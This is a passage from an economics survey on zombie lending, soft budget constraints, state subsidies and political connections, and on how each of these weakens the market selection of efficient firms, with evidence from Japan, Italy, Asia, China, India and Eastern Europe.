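Peek and Rosengren (2003), in *Unnatural Selection*, examined loans from individual lenders to listed Japanese firms between 1993 and 1999. Firms with a lower return on assets or fewer liquid assets were more likely to get additional loans. This tendency was somewhat stronger at banks whose reported capital was close to the required minimum, and it was also stronger at a firm's main bank, which by custom monitors the firm and helps it in a crisis. Insurers and other non-bank lenders without ties to the firm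 showed no significant tendency to lend this way. The banks do not seem to have been picking firms that were about to recover, because between 1996 and 1998 the share prices of firms with growing loans did about 2.4% worse than average over the following year.

The role of bank capital is disputed. Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016) re-examined the estimates in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005)* and concluded that banks had moved credit from viable to unviable firms regardless of how much capital the banks had.

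A more basic difficulty is that firms with falling profits need to borrow more, so an increase in their loans could reflect their own demand. Such a firm may also be well run and only temporarily short of cash. *Lending to Unhealthy Firms in Japan during the Lost Decade* (Chakraborty and Peek, 2016) therefore separates financial distress from technical inefficiency, measured by how much 1,008 manufacturing firms produced from their labour and capital. Less profitable firms had borrowed more even in the boom of the 1980s, when banks had few losses to hide. In the 1990s, healthy main banks and secondary lenders tended to increase loans to the more productive firms. Unhealthy main banks tended to increase loans to the less productive ones, and unhealthy firms tended to become less productive after borrowing more from these banks.

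So evergreening did happen, but much of what looked like it may have been ordinary lending to firms in temporary difficulty. However, Chakraborty and Peek studied only manufacturing, where zombies were least common.

### Identifying zombies by their interest payments

If researchers define zombies as firms with low profits, they will inevitably find that industries full of zombies have low profits. Caballero and colleagues avoided this by looking for signs of subsidised credit. For each firm and year, they calculated the least interest that even an excellent borrower would have to pay:

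minimum interest = short-term loans × short-term prime rate + long-term loans × average long-term prime rate over five years + bonds × lowest convertible-bond rate in five years

The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers. Convertible bonds pay unusually low interest because their holders can exchange them for shares. A firm that paid less interest than the minimum counted as a zombie.

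If a firm has short-term loans of 100, long-term loans of 200 and bonds of 100, and the minimum rates on them are 2%, 3% and zero, its minimum interest bill is 2 + 6 + 0, or 8. If it paid only 6, its average interest rate was half a percentage point below the minimum for the best borrowers, and its bank was probably subsidising it.

By this test, between 5% and 15% of listed Japanese firms were zombies in the years up to 1993. The share stayed above 25% after 1994 and reached about 30% in the early 2000s. Zombies tended to be small and held about 15% of all firms' assets. Their share of assets rose from about 3% to 10% in manufacturing and from 4% to 20% in construction. Manufacturers faced foreign competition, so keeping zombies alive in that sector would have required larger subsidies.

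The test can classify a sound firm as a zombie if the firm repays a loan during the year, because its interest is then low compared with its debt at the start of the year. Counting only firms that failed the test three years running lowers zombies' share of assets in 2002 from 15% to under 9%. The test also misses firms that a bank supports by lending at a normal rate so that they can repay old loans, and it failed to flag many firms that the Japanese business press listed as deeply troubled.

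### How zombies crowd out healthy firms

A surviving zombie keeps selling its products and employing its workers, which holds prices down and wages up. If a healthy firm's price fell from 100 to 97 and its costs rose from 90 to 92, its profit would halve. It would then have less reason to expand and less to offer a lender as security. Its bank may also have less money to lend. This harm to healthy firms is called congestion.

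Caballero and colleagues modeled how congestion affects the opening and closing of firms. Suppose 100 existing firms and 100 possible new ones each draw a productivity score, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. Crowded markets are harder to profit from, so a firm operates only if its score is above a threshold equal to half the number of firms in the market. In equilibrium, the threshold is 50, and 50 firms from each group operate. A recession then adds 12 to the threshold.

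| | Before the recession | Recession, no support | Recession, banks prevent extra closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old firms closing | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| New firms opening | 50 | 44 | 42 |
| Firms operating | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| Score an old firm needs | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| Score a new firm needs | 50 | 56 | 58 |

With bank support, an old firm with a score of 51 stays open while a new firm with a score of 57 can't profitably start. This support lowers the average score of operating firms from 78 to about 77. The loss is small in this example, but it recurs as long as the support lasts.

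The Japanese data mostly fit the model. In the late 1990s, job losses rose in all four broad sectors that Caballero and colleagues could compare, but rose less where zombies had become more common. Job creation fell most in construction and hardly changed in manufacturing. Productivity also tended to grow more slowly in industries where zombies had spread. Within manufacturing, though, leaving out two unusual industries weakened that relation by more than half.

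Two studies of firm exit found that in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed were more productive than those that survived. This is worse than weak selection because it would lower average productivity. But another study found that among small firms, poor performers still paid higher interest and were more likely to close.

The main test of congestion was whether healthy firms did worse when their industry had more zombies. When zombies' share of an industry's assets rose by 10 percentage points, healthy firms' annual investment was lower by about 2.3% of their capital, and their employment grew about 0.7 points more slowly. Caballero and colleagues calculated that if zombies' share of wholesale trade had stayed at its earlier level, the typical healthy firm there would have invested an additional 43% of its capital between 1993 and 2002, equal to more than three and a half years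 of normal investment.

An industry slump might also have reduced investment at healthy firms while creating more zombies. To allow for this, Caballero and colleagues made a lower estimate based on how much more investment fell at healthy firms than at zombies. By that estimate, the loss in wholesale trade was 17% of capital.

### Whether the harm to healthy firms is real

Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020) showed in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* that comparing healthy firms with zombies, which is meant to remove the effect of a slump, can indicate harm from zombie lending where none exists.

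Suppose firms' growth rates follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and researchers label firms that shrink by more than 10% as zombies. A recession then lowers every firm's growth by 5 points. No firm affects any other.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies' share of firms | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Average growth of healthy firms | 6.4% | 2.9% |
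| Average growth of zombies | −14.4% | −15.3% |
| Gap | 21 points | 18 points |

When growth falls across an industry, the weakest healthy firms become zombies. They perform better than the existing zombies, so they raise the zombie average, and the gap between the two groups narrows as the number of zombies rises. In a standard regression, this narrowing would look like proof that zombies hurt healthy firms. Most studies adjust for industry-wide changes in each year, but that removes only the shared fall in growth, not the change in the gap. Schivardi and colleagues proved that the gap narrows under fairly general conditions, as long as zombies are a minority and perform below average.

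Caballero and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, so they defined zombies by interest payments rather than performance. They also ran a similar regression on American firms and found no effect on investment, which suggested that the method did not produce one automatically. But Schivardi and colleagues argue that the interest test has the same weakness, because if banks mainly subsidise borrowers that are doing badly, the test still indirectly sorts firms by performance.

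Caballero and colleagues found that the productivity gap between healthy firms and zombies in Japan widened as zombies spread, which does not fit the criticism well. If a shift in the groups explained everything, the gap should also have narrowed. But the result is fragile, because it disappeared when they adjusted for each firm's lasting characteristics. The Japanese estimates therefore establish neither how much harm congestion did nor that it was harmless.

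### Italy and the case for leniency

A better test needs a cause of zombie lending that is independent of how local firms are doing. *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis* (2017), by the same three economists, uses differences in bank capital. Italy had a deep recession after 2008 and, unlike other euro-area countries, did not use public money to strengthen its banks. The economists had records of almost all business loans from 2008 to 2013. They counted a firm as a zombie if it had large debts and its return on assets over three years was below the interest rate that the safest firms paid.

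The researchers first compared banks that lent to the same firm, so the firm's need for credit could not explain differences in their lending. Banks short of capital cut lending to healthy firms more than other banks did, and were less likely to end their relationship with a zombie. They then compared industries in different provinces by how much capital the local banks had. Each bank lent in many places, so trouble in one local industry had little effect on its capital.

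Where banks were weak, zombies grew faster, but the effect on healthy firms' growth was negligible. Healthy firms used their cash and raised money from shareholders, and few wanted to expand in such a deep recession anyway. Businesses that bought from industries with many zombies grew faster, as did local services, probably because zombie lending kept their suppliers and customers in business.

Zombie lending did little to deepen the recession, but it weakened market selection by keeping some zombies alive at the expense of better firms. Schivardi and colleagues estimated that raising weak banks' capital to the median would have increased the failure rate of zombies by 0.4 percentage points and reduced that of other firms by 0.2 points, or about a tenth. They accept that this could matter a great deal for efficiency in the long run.

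This supports leniency in a severe recession, when workers who lose their jobs may not find others and a closed supplier is hard to replace. Caballero and colleagues also acknowledged that their model could not show whether the loss of productivity outweighed the benefit of lower unemployment. Leniency also wastes less money in a recession that hits firms almost at random. Schivardi and colleagues forecast that during the pandemic lockdowns of 2020, Italian zombies would be short of about €7 billion in cash by December, and other firms €65 billion.

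Other European research is less reassuring. A study of Portugal by Laura Blattner and colleagues found that weak banks reduced the growth and productivity of healthy firms. Belinda Tracey (2025) used a model of euro-area firms to compare economies with and without lenient lending, and concluded that leniency had reduced output and productivity. This approach avoids the problem of shifting groups, but its results depend on assumptions about how firms and banks behave. *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation* (2024) describes the wider economic effects as still poorly understood.

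### Ten Asian economies

Most recent studies identify zombies by the interest coverage ratio, which is operating profit divided by interest payments. A firm usually counts as a zombie if the ratio stays below 1 for three years. The ratio is easy to calculate, but it depends on interest rates as well as on the firm. A firm with debts of 100 and a profit of 3 has a ratio of 0.75 at an interest rate of 4% and 1.5 at 2%. A bank can therefore remove a firm from the count by cutting its interest enough, although the same cut would make the firm a zombie under the Japanese test.

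*Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (Hofmann, Liu and Shim, 2026) applied the coverage ratio to about 717,000 firms in ten economies, including China, India and South Korea. Between 2008 and 2021, zombies' share of firms rose from 11% to 17%, and their share of debt from 9% to 20%. About 95% of zombies were still zombies a year later, partly because a firm stopped counting as one only after three good years in a row. The figure was 73% in the Italian study, which had no such rule.

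The Asian data also show signs of evergreening. When bad loans at a firm's banks rose by 1 percentage point, firms that were never zombies had about 1.6% less debt, while firms that were always zombies had about 7% more. Foreign banks with many bad loans persisted more in lending to zombies, but domestic banks with many bad loans cut back, perhaps because supervisors pressured them.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated congestion by comparing healthy firms in industries with more and fewer zombies. Where zombies' share of an industry's assets was 10 percentage points higher, healthy firms' sales growth was about 1.7 points lower the following year. Their return on assets was about 0.1 points lower, which is small next to their average of nearly 5%. This method does not rely on the gap between healthy firms and zombies, but the results could still reflect, for example, a slump in one country's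 steel industry that creates zombies and hurts healthy steelmakers at the same time.

China provides more direct evidence on prices. In 2016 the government began forcing capacity cuts in coal, steel and several other industries. Zombies' share of assets in those industries fell from 18% to under 4% by 2019, and surviving firms' profit margins recovered. European import prices for the affected products rose by about 12% relative to other manufactured imports. That rise is consistent with zombies having held prices down, but closing that many factories would probably have raised prices even if healthy firms had owned them.

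Hofmann and colleagues estimate that the increase in zombies lowered growth and inflation in the region as a whole by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The growth estimate is based on only about 100 yearly observations and is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for investment, credit and population growth.

### Why leniency lasts

Even if leniency helps in a deep recession, it is hard to end, for reasons Viral Acharya, Simone Lenzu and Olivier Wang explained in *Zombie Lending and Policy Traps* (2021). In their model, a central bank can deal with a small shock by cutting interest rates, but after a large one that is not enough, so regulators also let banks operate with too little capital. The weakest banks then lend to the least productive firms, and congestion from these firms reduces what healthy firms can earn. This leaves the economy weaker, so that withdrawing support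 would cause a recession. A government that cares mostly about the near future therefore keeps extending the support.

Suppose ending support would cost 2% of a year's output immediately and then add 0.5% every year after that. The government would break even after four years, so if it faces an election in two, it will probably wait. If another two years of zombie lending raise the immediate cost to 3%, the next government will need six years to break even and will find it even harder to stop. This trap depends on congestion, so it is much weaker if zombies do as little harm to healthy firms as the Italian study suggests.

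### Insolvency reform

A bank has less reason to renew a bad loan if it can recover its money quickly when the borrower fails. *Insolvency regimes, zombie firms and capital reallocation*, by Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, uses a questionnaire to compare insolvency rules across OECD countries. It finds that less capital may stay in zombie firms after reforms that make restructuring easier and reduce the personal consequences of failure for entrepreneurs. Such reforms work partly by helping weak firms restructure, as well as by speeding up closures.

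*Zombies, Insolvency Reform, and Misallocation of Capital* (Nilsson Hakkala and Kumar, 2026) covers firms in 22 economies from 2003 to 2024. After effective insolvency reforms, creditors recovered more and cases ended sooner. Zombies and other distressed firms had less debt and paid more for it, while firms that had previously struggled to borrow got more money to invest. Productivity rose by 3.5% over five years because capital moved to firms that could make better use of it. However, governments often pass such laws along with other reforms, which may explain some of these changes.

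The effects of two reforms in India depended on how banks responded. After a 2002 reform made bad loans easier to resolve, lenders moved credit from zombies to healthy firms. *Resolving Zombie Lending With Collateral Reform* (2021) estimates that this shift accounted for nearly all of an 18.7% improvement in how efficiently the economy allocated its resources. A 2016 bankruptcy law achieved much less at first. According to *Unearthing Zombies*, banks short of capital did not want to record the losses, and state-owned banks also had political reasons to avoid doing so. Banks recognised about five times as much zombie credit only after regulators limited their freedom to decide which loans were bad. Even then, the banks with the most zombie borrowers redirected little credit to healthy firms.

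Closing zombie firms also puts their employees out of work, which is one reason governments tolerate evergreening. Caballero and colleagues suggested that Japan might have gained enough from closing its zombies to pay for very generous help for those workers.

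## State ownership and subsidies

A government that owns a firm, or subsidises it every year, supports it before it gets into trouble, whereas a bank usually becomes lenient afterwards. The government also usually wants something besides profit in return. Djankov and Murrell explain in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition* (2002) that in a socialist economy, the yearly plan guaranteed a firm's working capital, and its investment projects automatically received long-term credit. In return, the firm helped to carry out the state's welfare policies and very rarely dismissed anyone. Governments in market economies also keep shipyards open in poor regions, or pay for domestic steel that would be cheaper to import.

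When a government gives a state firm unprofitable duties, the firm's losses are weak evidence of bad management. Hu, Lin and Yan (2021), in *Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity*, call such duties policy burdens and trace the soft budget constraints of Chinese state firms to them. Suppose a steelworks loses 10 million a year and employs workers it doesn't need because the government asked it to. The manager blames the whole loss on those workers, but they might cost only 4 million, with bad management causing the other 6 million. If the government can't tell how much each contributes, it has to either cover the losses from bad management too or refuse to pay for something it requested.

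In *Policy burden, privatization and soft budget constraint*, Lin and Li (2008) argue that competition and privatisation may not help while firms still carry policy burdens. More competition makes soft budgets more likely, presumably because a firm without monopoly profits can no longer pay for the extra workers itself. Privatisation can make matters worse because a private owner who keeps any overpayment has even more reason to exaggerate the cost of the burden.

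### Surplus workers and excess bonuses

Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, examined where the losses of Chinese firms came from. According to Djankov and Murrell's summary, the study covered 681 firms from 1980 to 1994. The firms would have avoided 38% of their losses if they had employed no "non-production" workers, a category that included cleaners and political counsellors. Bonuses above the government's limits accounted for 39% of losses. Without investments that earned poor returns, the average firm's profit margin would have been 2.3% instead of −8.7%. These figures can't be added together, because removing the bad investments alone would have more than eliminated the average loss.

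The 38% is probably too high, since a factory needs some cleaners. The government may have wanted the surplus jobs, but these firms paid bonuses above the limits it had set, so a large part of the losses seems to have benefited the firms' own staff rather than any public aim. Firms that lost money also did not respond by cutting surplus staff, poor investments or bonuses, which is consistent with their counting on a rescue.

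Surplus jobs were politically hard to cut. Bai, Li and colleagues (2000) link the slow reform of state firms in former planned economies to the risk that mass unemployment would cause unrest before a social safety net existed.

### Harder budgets after socialism

In the 1990s, governments in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union cut support to many state firms within a few years. Djankov and Murrell combined 31 statistical analyses of the results, from 11 studies, and found that firms with harder budgets restructured more. The combined test statistic was 8.4, and researchers usually look for about 2. If Djankov and Murrell used the standard formula, which adds up the individual statistics and divides by the square root of their number, the average analysis scored only about 1.5 and would not have been convincing alone. That formula is meant for independent analyses, but several of these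 came from the same study, so the combined figure overstates the certainty.

In most of the estimates Djankov and Murrell report, soft budgets lowered productivity growth by 3 to 6 percentage points. But the average partial correlations were only about 0.03 in Eastern Europe and 0.07 in the former Soviet republics. Squaring them shows that the hardness of a firm's budget explained less than half a percent of the variation left after accounting for other factors.

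Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments support weak firms, which would do worse than others even if the support did no harm. When Djankov and Murrell gave more weight to studies that dealt with this problem better, the combined statistic fell to 6.8, and to 2.3 for the former Soviet republics alone. They accept that this weighting doesn't remove the problem.

A survey of 249 Mongolian firms that had gone through mass privatisation, some of them still mainly state-owned, came closer to measuring softness as Kornai defined it. Managers reported how much help they would expect from the government if a fall in revenue threatened jobs. About 73% expected none, and 14% expected the government to make up at least half of the shortfall. Among firms in which the central government still owned a majority, 31% expected that much. Estimates based on the survey suggest that privatisation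 cut the share of firms with soft budgets from 78% to 23%. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Lin and Li, unless the privatised firms had also been freed of their policy burdens.

In partly privatised firms, however, a state stake was associated with more restructuring than ownership by managers and workers was.

*Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, by Coricelli and Djankov, used data on more than 4,000 Romanian firms and found that harder budgets led firms to shed workers, which is only one part of restructuring. Another part is developing new products and markets, which in the paper's model requires outside finance that a hard budget does not provide. Romania also tried to make layoffs easier by offering workers at large loss-making firms a year's wages to leave. The scheme failed because the government kept financing the same firms, so they had little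 reason to shrink.

### Misallocation in China and India

State support can also keep capital and workers in firms that use them poorly. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much output is lost this way. They compared plants by revenue productivity, the money value of what a plant produces from a given amount of capital and labour. In their model, an efficient plant in an undistorted market expands, lowering its price, until its revenue productivity matches that of other plants. A plant with unusually low revenue productivity is therefore too large, perhaps because it gets cheap loans, while one with unusually high revenue productivity is too small, perhaps because it can't borrow.

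Under simplifying assumptions, the loss for an industry is

loss in log productivity = (σ/2) × variance of log revenue productivity

where σ measures how easily buyers switch between plants' products. Hsieh and Klenow set σ at 3. If the standard deviation of log revenue productivity were 0.5, the loss would be 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.375, and removing the gaps would raise output by about 45%. With a standard deviation of 0.75, the gain would be about 130%.

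Hsieh and Klenow found that equalising revenue productivity would have raised manufacturing output by 87% in China in 2005 and 128% in India in 1994, with no additional capital or labour. The same method gives 43% for the United States in 1997, which suggests that some of the productivity gaps reflect measurement error or the ordinary costs of expanding and shrinking. They therefore treated American efficiency as the attainable level. This reduces the potential gain to about 31% for China (1.87 divided by 1.43), down from about 50% in 1998, and to 59% for India. The estimates depend heavily on σ, the assumed elasticity of substitution between firms' products. If σ were 5, the gain from full equalisation in China would be 184% instead of 87%. Hsieh and Klenow also could not rule out that the Chinese and Indian data contain more errors than the American data.

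Chinese state plants had 41% lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, which is consistent with subsidies keeping them open despite low profits. But state ownership explained only a small part of the misallocation, most of which was among plants with the same type of owner. When Hsieh and Klenow equalised revenue productivity only within each ownership type, the calculated productivity gains were 8.2% lower in 1998 and 2.4% lower in 2005 than when they equalised it regardless of owner.

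India shows that a government can weaken selection without subsidising anyone. Many firms there needed a licence to expand, and some industries had size limits, until the government began removing these rules in 1985. Hsieh and Klenow studied industries that stopped needing licences in 1991. Before the change, plants whose efficiency had risen fastest had much higher revenue productivity than those whose efficiency had fallen most, which suggests that they couldn't get the inputs to grow. Afterwards the difference was about half as large.

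### China keeps its large state firms

In the late 1990s the Chinese government adopted the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small". It closed or sold small state firms and merged large ones into conglomerates whose managers were supposed to pursue profit. Hsieh and Song (2015), in *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small*, found that by 2007 more than 80% of the state-owned industrial firms of 1998 had closed or become private. The share of firms closing each year shows how abruptly protection ended:

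| | 1991–95 | 1998–2007 | 2007–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State firms | 0.9% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Private firms | 13.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |

Out of 100 state firms, 91 would survive ten years at the first rate and 24 at the second. The firms that closed had produced about half as much per worker in 1998 as the state firms that survived. Officials seem to have done roughly what market selection is supposed to do, although they kept many small firms and closed some large ones.

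The closures nevertheless contributed little to growth. Hsieh and Song estimate that closing and privatising state firms accounted for about 3% of industrial growth between 1998 and 2007. Firms that remained under state control and new state firms together accounted for 21%, and the private sector for most of the rest. As with American concrete plants and iron ore mines, changes within firms mattered more than removing the worst ones. The calculation does not measure whether the closures prompted surviving firms to improve, in which case the policy contributed more than the estimate suggests.

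Part of the survivors' improvement came from shedding workers, as the government had largely stopped protecting jobs. Their employment fell from 12.7 million to 9.3 million, a drop of 27% based on the paper's table, though its text gives about 40%. Output per worker rose from about 60% of the level at surviving private firms to 75%. Output per unit of capital rose only from about 35% to 47%, and privatised firms were also well behind on this measure. Hsieh and Song suggest that both groups continued to get capital on favourable terms.

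The workers bore much of the cost. China Labour Bulletin, citing official figures, counts 21 million layoffs from state firms between 1994 and 2005.

### Subsidies spread among competitors

So far, state support has mostly weakened selection. Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) argue in *Industrial Policy and Competition* that state support can instead increase competition if it draws several firms into the same market.

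In their model, two leading firms would rather work in separate markets, where each faces only weak rivals. Suppose those rivals' costs are 25% higher than the leaders', and an innovation would cut a leader's costs by 20%. A leader with an idea chooses how much effort to put into making it work. In a market of its own, it puts in enough for a 16% chance of success. If a subsidy brings both leaders into one market, the price falls and sales rise, so a cost cut applies to more units, and the chance of success rises to 20%. But if the leaders were certain to collude whenever neither had a cost advantage, the chance would be only 10%. In this example, bringing them together increases innovation only if the probability of collusion is below 40%.

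Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, leaving out firms with foreign owners or majority state ownership. For each industry in each city, they measured how widely the government spread its support, excluding whatever the firm in question received. Moving from a single recipient to a perfectly even spread was associated with productivity 3% to 4% higher for subsidies, 6% to 8% higher for cheap loans and 9% to 10% higher for tax breaks. For subsidies, a more realistic change of one standard deviation in the spread was associated with productivity only about 1% higher. The effect was roughly three times as large when the researchers gave more weight to subsidies for younger firms.

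They also found that directing subsidies to industries that were already competitive made no detectable difference, which weakens part of their argument. And an industry that is booming for other reasons may attract more firms, more subsidies and better technology at the same time.

The effect on selection was mixed. Market share moved slightly less towards productive firms where subsidies were spread more evenly, although an even spread of cheap loans or tax breaks had the opposite effect. Subsidies helped market share move to productive firms only when younger firms received more of them. The paper reports the same for larger firms, but that estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Shifts in market share accounted for only about 5% of industry productivity, so the benefit came mainly from firms improving rather than from selection among them.

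### Support tied to exports

A small country's market may not support enough steelmakers or shipbuilders for them to compete with each other. Aghion and colleagues suggest that South Korea solved this problem by making the firms it supported compete on world markets. In the 1960s and 1970s, its government gave firms cheap credit and protection from imports, but it also set export targets and reviewed the results every month. Exports were harder to fake than business plans because foreign customers had no reason to help the Korean government.

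Exports are still an imperfect test because they measure sales, not efficiency. If a firm makes a product for 100, sells it abroad for 90 and receives support worth 15, it meets its target and earns 5 while wasting resources. Other countries may also respond with duties. *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese firms with larger subsidies are more likely to face foreign anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, which wipe out about a quarter of the revenue growth that the subsidies would otherwise create.

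Success can also make support harder to withdraw. Korea's exporters grew into conglomerates that lenders considered too big to fail. One of the largest, Daewoo, kept borrowing until it collapsed in 1999.

### Who receives support and when it ends

The replicator equation shows why the spread of support matters. Support that raises every firm's growth equally leaves the differences between firms unchanged. In the earlier example, two firms start with half the market each and grow at 10% and 4% a year. Adding 4 percentage points of support has very different effects depending on who gets it:

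| Firms receiving support | Better firm's share after ten years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.7% |
| Weaker firm only | 54.6% |
| Both | 63.2% |
| Better firm only | 71.5% |

Support for one chosen firm therefore strengthens selection if the government chooses well and weakens it if the government chooses badly. Supporting every competitor is safer, because the government doesn't need to know which is best. Governments can tie support to results to try to reach the last row without guessing, but this works only if officials subtract the support when they measure the results.

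Equal support preserves selection through growth but can stop selection through exit. If the weaker firm would have gone bankrupt without the 4 points, it stays open, slowly loses market share and continues to use workers and capital. Whether it closes depends on whether the government is willing to end the support. The government faces the same commitment problem as with a rescue, except that every supported firm has employees and local politicians who will object to losing the support.

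### Too many rivals in China

Chinese manufacturing now has overcapacity, falling prices and growing losses, the opposite of the problem with a protected monopoly. Davis and Kelly describe this pattern, which people in China call "involution", in *China debt overhang leads to rising share of ‘zombie’ firms*. They count a firm as a zombie if its operating earnings, before taxes and depreciation, don't cover its interest in a given year. By this test, zombies' share of manufacturing assets rose from 4% in 2020 to 11% in 2024. The test may count some firms that only had a bad year, and it misses firms that can pay their interest but can't afford to replace their machines.

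Part of the explanation is that firms can keep borrowing. Capital controls keep household savings inside China, so state-owned banks are in little danger of losing their funding and can renew bad loans. Another likely cause is that provinces and cities own their own firms. According to Hsieh and Song, when the central government reorganised the steel and car industries, provinces received two of the five large steel groups, and Shanghai's government kept the largest car maker.

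Suppose ten provinces each have a car maker, but the market has room for only five. Each maker loses 2 billion a year. Its province covers the loss because closure would cost the province 3 billion a year in wages and taxes. No province wants to be the one that closes its firm. Together, the provinces spend 20 billion a year on support, while closing five firms would cost 15 billion a year and let the other five break even. The national loss would be smaller if the surviving firms hired some of the workers.

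When governments cover firms' losses, selection can be weak even if price competition is fierce. In the earlier example of three firms with unit costs of 72, 85 and 98, a fall in price from 100 to 75 should force out the two weaker firms. If their local governments cover their losses of 10 and 23 a unit, both stay, and the best firm's profit falls from 28 a unit to 3. If the price then fell to 70, the best firm would also lose money, and it could be the first to close if no government supported it.

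Buyers still benefit from the low prices, and some of the progress in lowering production costs may last. Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) note in *The Power of Industrial Policy* that the cost of making solar panels has fallen dramatically over two decades as China became a global producer, partly because of industrial policy. But when a subsidized firm sells below cost, its government pays part of the customer's bill, and many of those customers are abroad.

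Chinese authorities have announced a campaign against involution in ten leading manufacturing industries. Rising profits alone would not show that the campaign had restored selection, because the authorities can raise prices either by closing weak factories or by discouraging discounts. The capacity cuts that began in 2016 reduced the number of zombies. If the price in the example recovered to 90 because the firm with costs of 98 had closed, the remaining firms would be more efficient on average. If it recovered because officials had stopped firms from cutting prices, the high-cost firm would lose 8 a unit instead of 23, and its local government could afford to keep it open almost three times as long.

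## What protected firms are selected for instead

A steelmaker with high costs can stay open for years if its local government covers its losses. Selection still applies to it, because the government could stop paying. But the steelmaker survives by staying useful to officials, and making steel more cheaply may not make it much more useful to them.

Protection can make firms' survival depend less on their efficiency. It can also make survival depend on other traits, or postpone closures until the protector runs out of money.

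### Measuring selection on a trait

Biologists measure selection with the Price equation. Let z be any trait of a firm, such as its efficiency, and let w be its relative growth, which is (1 + its growth rate) divided by (1 + the average growth rate). Then, with every average weighted by market share,

change in average z = Cov(z, w) + average of (w × the firm's own change in z)

The covariance is the strength of selection on the trait. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* calls it the selection differential. The last term covers firms that change themselves, and *Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* calls it the innovation effect. Among concrete plants and iron ore mines, competition seems to have worked mostly by leading firms to change themselves.

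Suppose three firms have equal market shares, and a government adds to a firm's growth for each politician it employs:

| | Efficiency | Politicians employed | Growth, no support | Growth, 2 points per politician | Growth, 4 points per politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 120 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Firm B | 100 | 1 | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Firm C | 80 | 3 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Covariance of efficiency with relative growth | | | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.24 |

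Without support, average efficiency rises from 100 to 100.5 in a year. With 2 points of support per politician, it rises only a quarter as fast. With 4 points, it falls to about 99.8, and the average number of politicians per firm starts to rise.

The covariance between efficiency and growth changes sign when support reaches about 2.7 points per politician. This threshold depends on how the number of politicians a firm employs varies with its efficiency, because support of k points per politician adds k × Cov(efficiency, politicians) to the covariance. Support would leave the covariance almost unchanged if efficient firms employed as many politicians as inefficient ones, and would strengthen selection for efficiency if they employed more.

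Inefficiency spreads in this example because it happens to accompany political contacts, not because any official prefers inefficient firms. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe call this kind of interaction between traits confounded selection, and argue that equations with a single trait can't deal with it. *Price's equation made clear* warns that not every covariance is selection. In real data, contacts and growth could go together simply because large, successful firms attract politicians.

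### When luck decides more

If support only weakens selection, luck has more influence on which firms do well. In the earlier example with random yearly shocks, a 6-point gap in growth put the better firm ahead after ten years in about two-thirds of cases. If support for the weaker firm narrows the gap to 2 points, the better firm is ahead in only about 56% of cases.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *drift-diffusion threshold*, describes a similar limit in biology. Selection can't reliably favor the fitter of two types if the difference in their fitness is much smaller than the noise, and the noise averages out only in large populations. An industry with three protected firms is a very small population, so efficiency may have little to do with which firm wins, even in the long run.

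### Rescues for firms with political connections

*Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) provides the best-known evidence that protection rewards other traits. It covers 450 listed firms in 35 countries that had political connections at the start of 1997. In most cases a top officer or large shareholder was a minister, member of parliament or head of state, and in others the link was through a relative or friend. The paper pairs each firm with an unconnected one of similar market value in a similar industry, usually in the same country.

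Between 1997 and 2002, governments rescued 51 of the connected firms and 20 of the others. The connected firms do not seem to have been in trouble more often. The two groups' average returns on assets did not differ significantly in four of the six years, and each group did worse in one of the other two. The difference in rescues also remained after adjusting for debt, profitability and size, which matters because similar averages could hide a few firms in severe trouble.

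Two years after a rescue, the connected firms' return on assets was 6.2 percentage points below that of comparable firms, while the unconnected firms' was 0.4 points above. Before the rescues, the two groups had lagged their peers by similar amounts. Governments may have been more willing to rescue connected firms with poor prospects, or those firms may have felt less pressure to change. The comparison includes only 15 rescues of unconnected firms, so the exact gap is uncertain.

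The number of rescues also needs care because 28 of the 51 were in Malaysia and Thailand, both hit by the Asian financial crisis. The difference is by far the largest for connections that Faccio and colleagues took from earlier studies, which may have concentrated on notorious cases. Among those 96 pairs, governments rescued 25 connected firms and 5 of the firms paired with them. Among the 306 firms with a politician as officer or large shareholder, governments rescued 23, compared with 11 of the firms paired with them. A direct connection therefore roughly doubled the chance of a rescue, which is still a large effect.

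### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

Political contacts can also help firms that are in no danger of failing. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) combined Italian records of firms, workers, patents and elections from 1993 to 2014. Local politicians in Italy can keep private jobs while in office, and they influence permits, licences and much of the paperwork that firms face. The study counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one local politician.

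In their 2018 working paper, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti found that about 4.5% of firms in the average industry were politically connected but accounted for a third of all employment. Allowing for size and market share, a connected firm's yearly risk of closing was about 8% lower than an unconnected firm's, and about 24% lower if the politician held a high office, such as mayor.

Employment at connected firms grew about 3 percentage points faster per year. That advantage is larger than the one associated with twice the productivity among the new American firms described earlier, although the samples are too different for a strict comparison.

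Output per worker grew 1.4 percentage points less per year at connected firms. Part of this gap could be temporary, since firms often need time to make good use of new hires.

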